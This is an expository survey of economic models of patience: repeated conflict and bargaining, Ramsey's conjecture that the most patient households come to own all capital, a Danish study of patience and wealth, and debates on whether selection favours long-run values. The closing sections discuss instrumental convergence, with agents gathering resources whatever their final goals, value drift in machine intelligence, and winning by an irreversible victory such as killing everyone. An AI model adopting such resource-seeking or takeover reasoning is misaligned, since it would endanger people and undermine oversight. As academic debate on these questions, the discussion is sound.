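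One side can't buy off the other either. At a discount factor of 0.9, armed peace is worth 600 to the two sides together, while each expects 460 from war. However they divide the 600, at least one side gets less than 460 and would rather fight. A stronger side demands a larger share, but the weaker side accepts a smaller one, so the threshold for war stays the same. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, note that some earlier explanations of war required one side's power to be declining and payments between the sides to be limited. In their model, identical rivals fight even if they can pay each other any amount.

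If $D$ is the damage from war and $A$ is what both sides together spend on arms per period, they fight when

$$\delta>\frac{D}{A+D}$$

Expensive arms make war more likely, because the winner no longer has to pay for them. If war destroys a fixed fraction of output, a poor country also loses less by fighting. McBride and Skaperdas suggest this as one reason low-income countries have many civil wars.

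An earlier paper, Skaperdas and Syropoulos's *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (1996), found that rivals waste more if they value the future more, if their resources can grow faster, if they start with more resources, and if conflict is more effective. But it did not distinguish war from a settlement under the threat of war. Michelle Garfinkel and Skaperdas added that distinction in 2000 and showed, in a model with a finite horizon, that rivals may fight even when neither misjudges the other.

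Starting with more resources seems to have opposite effects in the 1996 and 2005 models. In the 2005 example, arms spending is fixed, so larger output only raises the damage from war. When McBride and Skaperdas let each side choose its arms spending, arms grow in proportion to output, and output no longer affects whether the sides fight.

Patience still matters in that case because it raises the value of what the winner gets. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of all arms, output is 100 per period, and damage is 40. Each side then spends 40 on arms at a discount factor of 0.5 and 240 at 0.9. The threshold for war falls from 0.5 to 0.39. Few groups can spend more than twice a period's whole output, but some can borrow against victory. McBride and Skaperdas cite a report that rebel groups have raised money by selling rights to minerals they did not yet control.

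Their 2005 paper also covers wars that take several battles. Relative strength has five levels, at which a group's chance of winning the next battle is 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Each victory moves the winner up one level. If two equal groups fight to the end, the war takes 2.7 battles on average, and the winner of the first battle has an 87.5% chance of winning the war. A battle can therefore be worth fighting for its effect on later ones.

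Another common explanation of war is that the sides misjudge each other's strength. McBride and Skaperdas doubt that this explains long wars, because each side learns the other's strength by fighting. Civil wars since 1945 have lasted more than seven years on average, and the First World War continued long after the stalemate in the trenches was clear. They also suggest that people in ethnic and religious conflicts often value the future highly, because they identify with their group's future or hope for salvation. But they did not measure these people's patience, and a long war could have other causes, such as leaders who fear losing power if they make peace.

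### A laboratory test

McBride and Skaperdas tested the 2014 version of their model on 72 students. In each match, two students competed for 100 points per round and each paid a fee of 30, which stood for arms. Each student chose "split" or "flip" once per match. If both chose "split", each received 20 in every round. If either chose "flip", the computer picked a winner at random, who got 40 in the first round and 100 in every later one. The loser lost 30 in the first round and then got nothing. After each round, the match continued with a fixed probability, which took the place of a discount factor.

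| Probability of another round | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected points if both split | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Expected points if either flips | 5 | 55 | 155 |
| Share of choices to flip | 27% | 63% | 66% |
| Share of matches in which both split | 51% | 13% | 8% |

The model predicts flipping when the probability of another round exceeds one third, and the students flipped far more often above that threshold than at zero. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.75 made no significant difference overall. When there were no later rounds, nearly half of the matches still ended in conflict because either student could start it alone, even though it lowered both students' scores by 15 points on average.

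Fifty-four percent of the students flipped more often at each of the two higher probabilities than at zero. The share was 67% among students who said afterwards that they had flipped more as the probability rose and could explain why, and 20% among the others.

Pedro Dal Bó had used the same three probabilities in a 2005 experiment on the prisoner's dilemma, where students cooperated more when further rounds were more likely. Together, the experiments suggest that a greater chance of future rounds makes people cooperate more or fight more, depending on which the payoffs reward. However, students in the later experiment couldn't disarm, negotiate or reward a partner for past restraint, so it doesn't show whether real rivals would find a way to avoid fighting.

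In the experiment, arms also had no effect on the amount of damage. *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on that experiment, argues that heavier arms make war more destructive, which makes cooperation more likely. In the illustration, raising each side's arms spending from 20 to 40 lowers the threshold for war from 0.5 to 0.33 if damage stays at 40. If damage also doubles, the threshold stays at 0.5.

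### Bargaining over the terms

Patient rivals who can enforce a deal still have to agree on one. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) models two states that first choose between two deals and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the chosen deal sets the payoffs for mutual cooperation. Each state prefers a different deal, but both prefer either deal to none.

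Suppose a deal gives a state $z$ per year, cheating gives it $a$ until the other state notices, and mutual defection afterwards costs it $c$ per year. If the state discounts at a yearly rate $r$, and the other takes $\Delta$ years to notice and respond, it keeps the deal when

$$r\Delta\;\le\;\ln\frac{a+c}{a-z}$$

For example, let $a=2$, $c=1$ and $r=0.1$. A state that gets 0.5 from the deal will keep to it if the other can respond within 6.9 years. A state that gets only 0.1 will keep to it if the other can respond within 4.6 years. At $r=0.01$, both limits are ten times as long. More patient states can therefore enforce more deals, including lopsided ones.

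Two states have nothing to bargain over if they can enforce only one deal, but if they can enforce either of two, each may hold out in the hope that the other gives in. If the better deal is worth $x$ per year to a state and the worse one $y$, the state gains $(x-y)/r$ in present value when the other gives in, where $r$ is the discount rate. This gain grows without limit as $r$ falls to zero.

In Fearon's equilibria with delay, neither state knows when the other will give in, but each knows how likely this is at any moment. In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 1 per year, the worse deal is worth 0, and each state loses 5 per year without a deal. If the states do not agree immediately, they wait one year on average at a discount rate of 10%, and ten years on average at 1%.

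A state that holds out in this equilibrium does no better on average than one that gives in at once, because its loss from waiting offsets its chance of a better deal. Patient states wait longer, but the delay reduces the deal's value to them by the same share because they discount the future more slowly.

Fearon finds a similar pattern when neither state knows what delay costs the other. In an example with evenly spread costs, the expected delay is about $1/r$, roughly the states' mean horizon. Holding out then also signals low costs, because only a state with low costs can wait long.

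World trade talks seem to fit this account. According to Fearon, the last three rounds stalled over who would make concessions rather than how to monitor them. In the Kennedy Round, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority ran out. But such cases can't show that enforcement is the smaller problem, because states rarely negotiate seriously over deals they don't think they can enforce.

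The delay also depends on the states being unable to compromise. If they can propose any division and know each other's preferences, the standard models predict immediate agreement at any discount rate. If they can still propose any division but don't fully know each other's preferences, greater patience lengthens the delay in some equilibria and shortens it in others.

### Why the more patient bargainer gets more

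The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of immediate agreement in 1982. Two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the players wait one period and swap roles for the next offer.

Let $x$ be the share that player 1 keeps when proposing and $y$ the share that player 2 keeps when proposing. Player 2 accepts any offer that is at least as good as waiting a period and then keeping $y$, so player 1 offers exactly $\delta_2 y$. By the same reasoning, player 2 offers $\delta_1 x$. Therefore

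$$1-x=\delta_2\,y\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-y=\delta_1\,x$$

and solving for $x$ gives

$$x=\frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}$$

With discount factors of 0.99 for player 1 and 0.90 for player 2, player 1 gets about 92% of the total when making the first offer and about 91% when player 2 makes it. If both have a discount factor of 0.99, the first proposer gets 50.25%. The more patient player gets a larger share because the other would lose far more from a delay, even though they agree without one. This result requires each player to know how patient the other is. If impatient players could hide their impatience, they would have reason to pretend to be patient, which brings back the problem of signalling by delay.

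The threat of war can also give the more patient side a larger share. In the illustration with arms, a side with discount factor $\delta$ prefers peace if it receives at least $30+40\delta$ of the 100 units in every period. A side with a discount factor of 0.3 needs 42 units and one with 0.6 needs 54, which leaves 4 to bargain over. If the second side's discount factor is 0.9, it needs 66, and no fixed division can satisfy both. Armed peace with a fixed division is possible only if the two discount factors sum to at most 1.

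### Which effect prevails

Small changes to the illustration can raise the threshold for war or remove it:

| Change to the example | War beats armed peace if δ exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| The winner still has to spend 15 per period on arms | 0.62 |
| A treaty halves each side's arms to 10 | 0.67 |
| War destroys 90 instead of 40 | 0.69 |
| War permanently reduces output to 60 | never |
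| The loser recovers after two periods | 0.62 |
| The loser recovers after one period | never |

A patient agent gives little weight to war damage that lasts for only one period. If war reduces output permanently, a more patient agent gives more weight to that loss too. If war could destroy both sides and everything they compete for, very patient rivals in this example would fight only if the chance of that destruction was below 40%.

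The comparison also assumes that an agent values twice the resources twice as much. If its utility is instead the square root of what it receives, a certain 30 units gives it a utility of about 5.5, while an even chance of 100 or nothing has an expected utility of 5, so it prefers armed peace no matter how patient it is. Agents with sharply diminishing returns therefore have less reason to fight for everything, just as they have less reason to expand.

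In *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace*, Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023) model two states that arm, negotiate and possibly fight in every period. The winner of a war sometimes has a chance to eliminate the loser at a fixed cost. They assume that diplomacy never fails, so the states always reach the best outcome they can sustain. If elimination is impossible, patient states can live in disarmed peace, as the folk theorem suggests. If elimination is permanent, disarmed peace becomes harder to sustain as patience increases, and very patient states fight as soon as the opportunity comes.

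When the loser eventually recovers, it can retaliate, and some cooperation becomes possible again. Suppose two disarmed rivals split 100 per period, and either can arm and disable the other for five periods. After an attack, they will arm and fight whenever both are able to. At a discount factor of 0.9, a surprise attack benefits the attacker, who gives little weight to the wars that follow, but above about 0.97 the attacker is better off keeping the peace. Caro-Burnett and colleagues find that temporary elimination can also produce cycles of peace, war and recovery. Even without elimination, states that are not patient enough may have to arm whenever the disputed resource becomes more valuable, because the temptation to seize it grows.

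Courts, inspectors and other institutions can help rivals keep arms agreements, but they are expensive and take time to build. McBride and Skaperdas expect rivals who value the future more to be more willing to pay for them. In the illustration, whether this holds depends on what would happen without the institution. If the alternative is armed peace, an institution that makes disarmament safe is worth 20 per period to each side, or 2,000 in total at a discount factor of 0.99. If the alternative is war with fixed arms spending, it is worth only 40 at any discount factor, because war would also end the spending on arms. But if the rivals can arm as heavily as they like before the war, avoiding it is worth 260 to each at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 2,500 at 0.99.

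## Do the most patient agents end up owning everything?

Patience can decide who owns a resource even when nobody fights or bargains over it. Suppose that families live forever, trade in the same markets and differ only in their starting wealth and how much they discount the future. The more patient families save more, and over a long enough time even a small difference in saving outweighs any difference in starting wealth. At the end of his 1928 paper, Ramsey concluded that such a society would settle into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

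A family's consumption keeps rising or falling as long as the interest rate differs from its discount rate. The economy can therefore settle only when each family has reached either bliss, the ceiling on enjoyment, or subsistence, the least it can live on. For example, suppose 100 families share an income of 280 per year, and bliss requires an income of 10 and subsistence an income of 1. Then the 20 most patient families live in bliss and the other 80 at subsistence, because $20\times10+80\times1=280$. The interest rate must lie between the discount rates of the 20th and 21st most patient families.

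Twenty families can share the wealth in this model only because each stops saving when it reaches bliss, the point where more consumption would no longer make it better off. Most later economists dropped this limit, so a single family could end up owning everything.

### Why one household outlasts the others

Under the saving rule, a household's consumption grows only if $\delta R$ is above 1, so each household has a break-even interest rate of $1/\delta-1$. The earlier savers earned 5% however much they saved, but in a whole economy the interest rate falls as capital accumulates.

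Suppose two households do the same amount of work and together produce $2\sqrt K$ units per period with a total capital of $K$, which does not wear out. One more unit of capital adds $1/\sqrt K$ to output, and this is the interest rate if firms compete for capital. The owners of capital then receive half the output and the workers the other half. Household A has a discount factor of 0.95 and would keep its consumption constant at an interest rate of 5.3%. Household B has a discount factor of 0.90 and would do so at 11.1%. The table shows how each household, with logarithmic utility, would change its consumption from one period to the next while it has savings to draw on.

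| Total capital | Interest rate | Household A | Household B | Wage of each household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 11.1% | +5.6% | 0 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 10% | +4.5% | −1.0% | 5 |
| 225 | 6.7% | +1.3% | −4.0% | 7.5 |
| 361 | 5.3% | 0 | −5.3% | 9.5 |

When total capital is between 81 and 361 units, A saves while B runs down its savings. A stops adding to its savings when the interest rate falls to 5.3%, and at that rate B doesn't want to hold any capital. A ends up with all 361 units and consumes 28.5 per period, of which 19 is interest. B consumes its wage of 9.5. If B's discount factor were 0.949, it would still end up without capital, but much later.

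### Becker, Bewley, and Mitra and Sorger

In 1980, the economist Robert Becker proved that if households cannot borrow, the economy can come to rest only when the most patient household owns all the wealth and the others consume exactly their wages. *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) recounts this result. At rest, the interest rate must equal the most patient household's break-even rate, at which it keeps its wealth constant. If the rate were higher, that household would save more, and if it were lower, nobody would hold capital. The other households hold none at this rate because they all need a higher one.

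Impatient households fare worse when they can borrow against their future wages, as they can in Truman Bewley's 1982 proof. In his model, only the most patient household still consumes anything in the long run. In the example, B's future wages are worth about 180 today at an interest rate of 5.3%. If B borrowed and spent that much, it would owe its entire wage as interest in every later period, and A would eventually consume all 38 units of output.

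Neither proof shows that an economy without borrowing ever reaches Becker's resting point, and if time passes in discrete periods, it may not. Becker and Ciprian Foias proved in 1987 that every household except the most patient runs out of capital again and again, though it can hold some in between. Mitra and Sorger list later examples in which the economy moves in cycles or chaotically. In one, by Michael Stern, impatient households never lose all their capital for good. In another, even the most patient household runs out of capital infinitely often.

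A fluctuating economy gives impatient households a reason to save. If B earns 10 now and expects only 8 in the next period, it will save about 0.7 even at an interest rate of 5%, because it will need the money more then.

Mitra and Sorger returned to continuous time, which Ramsey had used, and proved the conjecture in its strong form. They assume that one household is strictly more patient than all others and that nobody can borrow. In every equilibrium, the most patient household then owns all the capital from some finite date on, and the interest rate, wages and consumption converge to their values at Becker's resting point. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* mentions changes to the model that also rule out the cycles in discrete time, such as having firms pay wages in advance.

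Households without capital still earn wages, which A's saving has raised. If both households had a discount factor of 0.90 and each owned half the capital, total capital would settle at 81 and each would consume 9 per period. When A is more patient and ends up owning all the capital, B consumes 9.5 per period. B also consumes more than A in the early periods.

Hayashi (2020), in *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution*, notes that the outcome is efficient in the standard model. If the households began with equal wealth and equal earnings, none would prefer another's whole path of consumption to its own. But Hayashi considers the inequality hard to defend if each "household" is a line of descendants, because the later members live with the consequences of their ancestors' choices.

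### When more than one household keeps its wealth

Ramsey described a society in which wealth doesn't concentrate. People in it care nothing for their heirs, start their working lives with no capital and use up their savings before they die. The patient save when young and spend when old, while the impatient borrow when young and repay later, leaving them in debt on average. The patient as a group own more at any time, but no fortune can grow for longer than one lifetime.

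Heirs can also differ from their parents. *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998) presents a model in which some people die each period and leave their wealth to heirs whose patience is random. More patient people are still richer on average, but nobody ends up with everything. If half of all heirs are patient, for example, a fortune has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing to ten patient heirs in a row.

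The conjecture that the most patient households end up owning everything assumes that each household's discount rate is fixed. If the rate instead rises with consumption, several households can hold capital in the long run. Suppose household A's discount rate is 2% plus 0.1 percentage points for each unit it consumes, and household B's is 4% plus the same increase per unit. At an interest rate of 6%, A's consumption settles at 40 and B's at 20. If either consumes more than this, it becomes less patient and runs down its wealth until its consumption returns to that level.

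Many economists have found it more natural to assume the opposite, that patience rises with wealth, because the rich seem to be more patient than the poor. A household slightly above its steady level of wealth then becomes more patient, saves more and moves further above it, while a household slightly below it keeps getting poorer. In Hayashi's own model, households can buy patience, for example through education, but it wears off unless they keep spending on it. Households that start with enough patience and capital invest in more of both, and their consumption grows without end. The others stop investing in patience, save less and lose everything. Society again splits into two classes, but a household's class depends on its starting wealth as well as its starting patience. Hayashi proves this for constant returns to capital and for returns that diminish slowly enough. Under some conditions,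 households may instead swing back and forth between the classes, further each time.

*Time Preference And The Distributions Of Wealth And Income* shows that the most patient households do not end up owning everything if people want wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys. Suppose that a household's utility in each period is the logarithm of its consumption plus a tenth of the logarithm of the wealth it keeps. At an interest rate of 4%, neither A nor B would save for later consumption alone, but with the added taste for wealth, A holds 12.5 times its wage and B about 1.7 times. Patience still makes A much richer, but B no longer runs its savings down to nothing, because it values each remaining unit more as its wealth shrinks.

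Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, study an economy that new households keep joining without any capital. Capital per head stays constant only if the patient households already there keep getting richer, so the interest rate must stay above their break-even rate. If it also stays above the break-even rate of the next most patient households, those households save too. Bouché and Pakhnin find that the economy can have one class of owners or several, and that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy on capital can move it from one to several. This result requires that firms can easily replace labour with capital.

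A tax on interest would have a similar effect if its rate rose with wealth. At an interest rate of 12%, A would stop saving when its marginal tax rate reached 56%, and B when its rate reached 7%, because each would then earn its break-even rate after tax. Both would own capital, though A would own more.

**Present bias.** Drugeon and Wigniolle (2018), in *On a Simple Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting Agents*, ask which household wins if they also differ in the present-bias factor $\beta$, the extra discount on everything after the current period. With logarithmic utility, a household consumes the share

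$$\lambda=\frac{1-\delta}{1-\delta+\beta\delta}$$

of its wealth, counting future wages as part of that wealth. The household with the lowest share ends up with everything. A household with $\delta=0.98$ and $\beta=0.5$ consumes 3.9% of its wealth per period, while one with $\delta=0.97$ and no bias consumes 3%. The second one wins, although it cares less about the distant future.

With other utility functions and a constant return to capital, the winner can depend on the return. Take household C with $\delta=0.93$ and no bias, and household D with $\delta=0.95$ and $\beta=0.6$, and let both have a curvature of 0.5 in the measure used earlier for savers. Drugeon and Wigniolle's formula then gives these changes in wealth per period:

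| Return | C, less patient but unbiased | D, more patient but biased |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −4.6% | −15.3% |
| 10% | +4.7% | +6.2% |

The order changes at a return of about 9.5%. D knows that its later selves will overspend, which makes saving less attractive. But D consumes only 3% of its wealth per period when the return is 10%, compared with 19% when it is 5%, so its bias wastes much less. A technical improvement that raises the return can therefore change who owns the economy in the long run.

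In this calculation, D foresees its own behaviour. If it were naive, it would accumulate even more, because it would trust its later selves to save. With a curvature above 1, naivety would instead make it accumulate less. An earlier article, *On impatience, temptation and Ramsey's conjecture* (Drugeon and Wigniolle, 2017), models households that are tempted to spend and lose utility when they resist. In that model, several households commonly keep some wealth.

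### When wrong beliefs cost more than impatience

All the households so far know what their savings will earn. In 1992 and 2006, the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied what happens when some traders misjudge the probabilities of future events. In their models, chance picks one of several states in each period, and traders can buy assets that each pay in only one state. A trader with logarithmic utility saves a share $\delta$ of her wealth and divides those savings among the assets in proportion to the probabilities she gives their states.

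Suppose trader 1 gave probability $q_1$ to the state that occurs, and trader 2 gave it $q_2$. They paid the same price for the asset that now pays out, so the ratio of their wealth changes by the factor

$$\frac{\delta_1\,q_1}{\delta_2\,q_2}$$

If the true probabilities of the states are $p$, then over many periods the winner is the trader with the highest value of

$$\ln\delta-\sum p\,\ln\frac{p}{q}$$

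The sum measures how far her beliefs are from the truth. It is zero if they are correct, and positive otherwise. The table applies this to bets on a fair coin.

| Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | ln δ | Cost of error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60% | −0.010 | 0.020 | −0.030 |
| 0.98 | 50% | −0.020 | 0 | −0.020 |
| 0.99 | 55% | −0.010 | 0.005 | −0.015 |

The patient trader who puts the probability at 60% loses to the less patient trader with correct beliefs. The ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's typically falls by 1% per period, and after a thousand periods it is less than 1/28,000 of its starting value. The trader who puts the probability at 55% beats both of them. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the more patient trader can put the probability as high as about 57% and still beat the less patient one.

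Blume and Easley showed in a 2006 paper that if traders can insure against every state and total output stays within fixed bounds, who survives depends only on the traders' discount factors and beliefs, and not on how much they dislike risk.

In their 1992 model, saving rates are fixed in advance, and a trader's betting rule can matter more than her beliefs. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. One trader knows this but boldly puts 90% of her savings on heads. Another wrongly believes the chance is 65% and puts 65% of her savings on heads. If both save the same share of their wealth, the second trader wins in the long run. A trader who saves more also has an advantage, whether she saves out of fear or for plans in the distant future.

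If traders can't insure against every risk, a trader with wrong beliefs can drive one with correct beliefs out of the market, for example because her mistakes lead her to save more.

### Patience and wealth in Denmark

Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020), in *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, tested whether patient people are richer. In February 2015 they invited 27,613 people who were born between 1973 and 1983 and had lived in Copenhagen at age seven to take part in an online experiment. About 13% (3,620) completed it.

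To measure patience, Epper and colleagues gave each participant ten blocks of points, worth about \$4 per block, and asked how many to take after 8 weeks and how many after 16. Blocks taken later earned between 5% and 25% more. The computer picked one choice at random from the whole experiment and paid it out in real money. A participant's patience score was the average share of blocks postponed in five such choices. Epper and colleagues then linked the scores to official wealth records and ranked people by wealth within their year of birth.

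| Comparison | Difference in wealth rank, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Most patient third and least patient third | 6–7 |
| Most educated third and least educated third | 7–8 |
| Richest third of parents and poorest third | 15 |
| Highest patience score and lowest | 11.4 |
| The same, after allowing for 70 other variables | 8.5 |
| The same, only people with little ready money | −1.4 (not significant) |
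| The same, only people with more ready money | 11.1 |

The last three rows adjust for education, income, school grades, parents' wealth, attitude to risk and similar factors. "Little ready money" means less than one month's income in bank deposits and other assets that are easy to sell. Many people in this group probably can't borrow any more, so the impatient ones can't run their wealth down further, and patience makes no visible difference. In money, the gap between the highest and lowest score is 215,000 kroner (about \$33,000), roughly half of the median person's wealth.

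Researchers can't assign patience at random, so the link may partly reflect an effect of wealth on patience, or something that Epper and colleagues did not measure. But the gap between the most and the least patient third was about the same in every year from 2001 to 2015, so a recent windfall or loss can't explain it. They also used a survey in which 2,548 people born between 1952 and 1955 described their attitude to the future when they were 18 to 21. Those answers were related to the respondents' wealth some thirty years later.

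The association between patience and wealth is large compared with that between education and wealth, but far weaker than Ramsey's two classes would imply. Patience scores alone account for about 1% of the variation in wealth ranks. In Denmark, the richest tenth own between 50% and 80% of the wealth, depending on the definition, but knowing how patient someone was in the experiment barely helps predict whether she belongs to that tenth.

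Part of the shortfall arises because the participants had had little time to accumulate wealth. The oldest were about 42. If two people start with equal wealth at 20 and follow the logarithmic saving rule with yearly discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, the more patient one is 2.3 times as rich after twenty years. Over that period, wages, house prices, inheritance and luck can easily outweigh differences in saving. After two hundred years, the more patient one would be about 3,800 times as rich, but by then several generations of heirs would have made their own choices.

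The experiment also could not identify the people who matter most to the conjecture. The smallest reward for waiting corresponded to 32% a year, and 19% of the participants postponed every block in all five choices. A person with a yearly discount rate of 1% and one with a rate of 10% would both have done so if they acted on those rates. In Ramsey's theory, a difference of that size among the most patient people determines who ends up with the capital.

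## Does selection favour long-run values?

Ramsey's conjecture is about wealth, but patience may bring other kinds of influence too. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argues that it does. His argument has five steps:

1. An agent that cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend itself, whatever it finally wants.
2. Agents with different long-run goals therefore compete in much the same way, and selection does not favour one such goal over another.
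3. Agents that care mostly about the near future use up their influence sooner. Patient investors end up richer, people who care about later generations may have more children, and people who care how the country will be governed in a century work towards that instead of trying to win today.
4. In a thousand years, the most influential people will therefore be those who today care what happens in a thousand years. "What natural selection selects for is patience."
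5. People's wishes for the distant future are mostly altruistic, so the future will probably be good.

The argument makes three claims that need separate support: long-run agents act alike, they win, and it is good if they win.

### Do different long-run goals lead to the same behaviour?

Christiano imagines one agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people and another that wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the first began by making people happy, the second would meanwhile expand and take most of the resources. The first agent therefore also gathers resources, or joins others to stop its rival's expansion, and pursues its real goal later.

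Suppose each of these agents starts with 100 units of wealth that grow by 5% per period, and a third agent starts with the same but consumes 4% of its wealth each period. After 100 periods, the first two own about 13,150 units each and the third owns 222. The behaviour of the first two up to that point does not reveal which of them wants happy people.

This is instrumental convergence applied to competitors, and it has the same limits. An agent that needs only one surviving site stops expanding early, and an agent with a faithful successor may give up its own existence. Even agents that want as much as possible act alike only if their goals allow the same means. Suppose the first agent also wants people to be happy in the meantime and spends 1% of its wealth on them each period. After 100 periods it has 37% as much wealth as its rival, and after 1,000 it has about 1/23,000 as much. *Video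 and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) treats such built-in disadvantages of good values as the hardest version of the problem.

Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*, predicts that selection will favour the long-run goal of having descendants. Evolution has given people a jumble of habits and desires that led their ancestors to have many descendants. In varied and changing surroundings, a creature that knows it wants more descendants could work out better how to get them. Hanson therefore expects that, with enough further evolution, our descendants, whether biological or artificial, will value having descendants as an end in itself. He expects their political system to make little difference. If an autocrat decided who may reproduce, selection would favour those who won the autocrat's approval, but they would want that approval as a means to reproduce.

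A perfect planner with a long-run goal other than reproduction could reproduce just as fast if it put off spending on that goal. Whether Christiano or Hanson is right therefore depends partly on whether the competition ever ends. If two equal rivals keep competing and one starts to spend 2% of its wealth per period on its goal, its share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to 12% in 100 periods. If it never starts spending, it never advances its goal. It can spend without weakening its competitive position only after the competition has ended.

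Hanson applies the same reasoning to altruism. Someone who builds a useful bridge and so leaves fewer descendants helps everyone now, but later generations will contain fewer people inclined to build bridges. He allows that the behaviour that maximises reproduction might sometimes serve other values too, but he doubts that this would last.

### Why evolution produced short-sighted creatures

People and animals mostly pursue goals that are close in time and benefit themselves, which seems to count against the claim that selection favours patience. One of Christiano's two explanations is that animals don't choose actions by working backwards from a distant goal. They could not see that food and offspring would serve some remote purpose, so they had to evolve to want these things directly. He sees a similar pattern in organisations, where those that value growth for its own sake expand aggressively,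 while others find it hard to expand merely as a means without compromising their values.

The other explanation is value drift. Parents who want to influence the future through their children can pass on their values only imperfectly, and a foundation can grow only by hiring people whose values gradually replace its founder's. Selection can act only on what one generation passes on to the next. For example, if a group's members leave 5% more heirs than other people, but a tenth of these heirs adopt the majority's values, the group shrinks by 5.5% per generation relative to the rest. Christiano expects machine intelligence to change this, because its makers might be able to set the next generation's values directly.

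Economists have studied in more detail how natural selection affects patience, and some of their models support Christiano. In a 1990 model by Hansson and Stuart, described in *Natural selection and saving*, selection leads people to save at the golden-rule rate. *Evolution of Impatience* (2015) lists this model among several in which evolution favours a discount factor of 1. The risk of death makes even a person with a discount factor of 1 act impatiently, so it does not by itself explain why people would evolve a lower one.

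In other models, impatience evolves because early offspring can soon have offspring of their own. Suppose an asexual species has two lineages whose members die after reproducing. Each member of the first has two offspring at age one, and each member of the second has three at age two. After six years, the first lineage is 64 times its original size and the second only 27 times. The late breeders would need four offspring each to keep up.

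Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, derive a general rule. Let $S$ be an individual's probability of surviving each period and $\varphi$ the factor by which the population grows per period. An individual that puts off a birth by one period is still alive to have it with probability $S$. By then the population is $\varphi$ times as large, so the offspring makes up a smaller share of it. Selection therefore favours individuals that treat births as if they had the discount factor

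$$\delta=\frac{S}{\varphi}$$

The corresponding discount rate, $-\ln\delta=\ln\varphi-\ln S$, is the population's growth rate plus its death rate. If the population grows by 1% per year and mortality is 2% per year, the discount factor is about 0.97.

A higher death rate does not necessarily make creatures less patient. If the yearly death rate rises from 2% to 3% at every age, including among newborns, the population's growth rate falls by about one percentage point. An individual is then less likely to live long enough for a later birth, but its rivals multiply more slowly, and the sum of the death rate and the growth rate stays about the same.

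The rule predicts less impatience than researchers have measured. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates of people's discount rates as high as 12% to 20% a year. Data from present-day hunter-gatherers suggest that yearly mortality in our evolutionary past ranged from about 1% at age ten to 4% at age sixty, and the population hardly grew over two million years.

To close this gap, Robson and Samuelson consider disasters that strike everyone at once, such as droughts and epidemics, which lower a population's long-run growth. A population that doubles one year and halves the next is back where it started, although its average growth factor is 1.25. If a disaster kills the same fraction at every age, however, early and late breeders lose equally, so the most successful schedule of births is the same as if survival were always at its average. Selection therefore produces the higher discount rate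 suited to a population that grows faster because it has no such swings.

Suppose that 2% of people die in an ordinary year, that one year in fifty brings a disaster that kills 90% of people at every age, and that long-run growth is zero. The predicted discount rate is then 6.6%, compared with 2% without disasters. Shared risk can thus explain a good deal of extra impatience, but the predicted rate is still only about half of a measured rate of 12%.

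Disasters that affect some ages more than others can also make the discount rate fall with age. Unlike the similar-looking present bias of the farmer who took the early feast, this pattern does not lead to reversals, because the rate depends on the individual's age and not on how far away the benefit is. Evolutionary models differ on how the rate changes over a lifetime. *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (Rogers, 1994) finds that young adults should discount more than their elders, while *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* concludes that discount rates are probably higher early and late in life than in between.

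Rogers also calculated a discount rate from the fact that a mother shares only half her genes with her daughter. If she saves something for her daughter to use at the age the mother is now, it counts half as much for the mother's genes as using it herself today. The discount rate is therefore $\ln 2$ per generation, or about 2% a year. *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (Robson and Szentes, 2008) shows that this figure does not generally follow. A mother of 20 who saves for her newborn waits 20 years until the child is her age, while a mother of 30 waits 30 years. To double their savings in that time, they would need yearly interest rates of about 3.5% and 2.3%, and a single market rate cannot match both.

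Robson and Szentes still agree that relatedness matters. If it halved the weight of a benefit with each generation, a benefit ten generations away would count for about 1/1,000 as much as one today. This discounting is a genetic counterpart of value drift, and an agent that could copy itself exactly would avoid it.

The evolutionary models are compatible with Christiano's claim about patience if one distinguishes final goals from means. An agent that cared only about how many descendants it had in a thousand years would also have two offspring at age one rather than three at age two. It would seem impatient because early births serve its distant goal. Natural selection produced creatures that behave roughly like this without having the goal, and their impatience can be counterproductive when circumstances change.

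### Do long-run agents win?

An agent with long-run goals may still lose if it lacks the skill to pursue them. In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson observes that farmers had to learn to plan a year ahead, and that today's organisations manage modest plans for a few years but fail at much longer ones. He still expects that competition, if it continues long enough, will produce organisations or other agents that care about the distant future and can plan for it, and that these will eventually dominate. A nation or firm that learns to do this gains an advantage for itself, so nobody needs to coordinate the change. Hanson's evidence is a historical trend towards longer plans, and he doesn't estimate how long the rest of the change would take.

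A commenter on Christiano's post doubted that stable long-run agents would exist in time. People would have to build them with altruistic values before much further evolution had taken place, and the agents would have to survive against competitors that did not plan far ahead. The commenter thought the first such agents might be too inefficient to compete. Christiano conceded that values could change a great deal during a transition to machine intelligence, and he put the chance that people would handle this well at more than 50%, but not at 90%. He was more confident about the competition itself, because he thought an agent unable to reason about the future could win in the long run only by an irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else.

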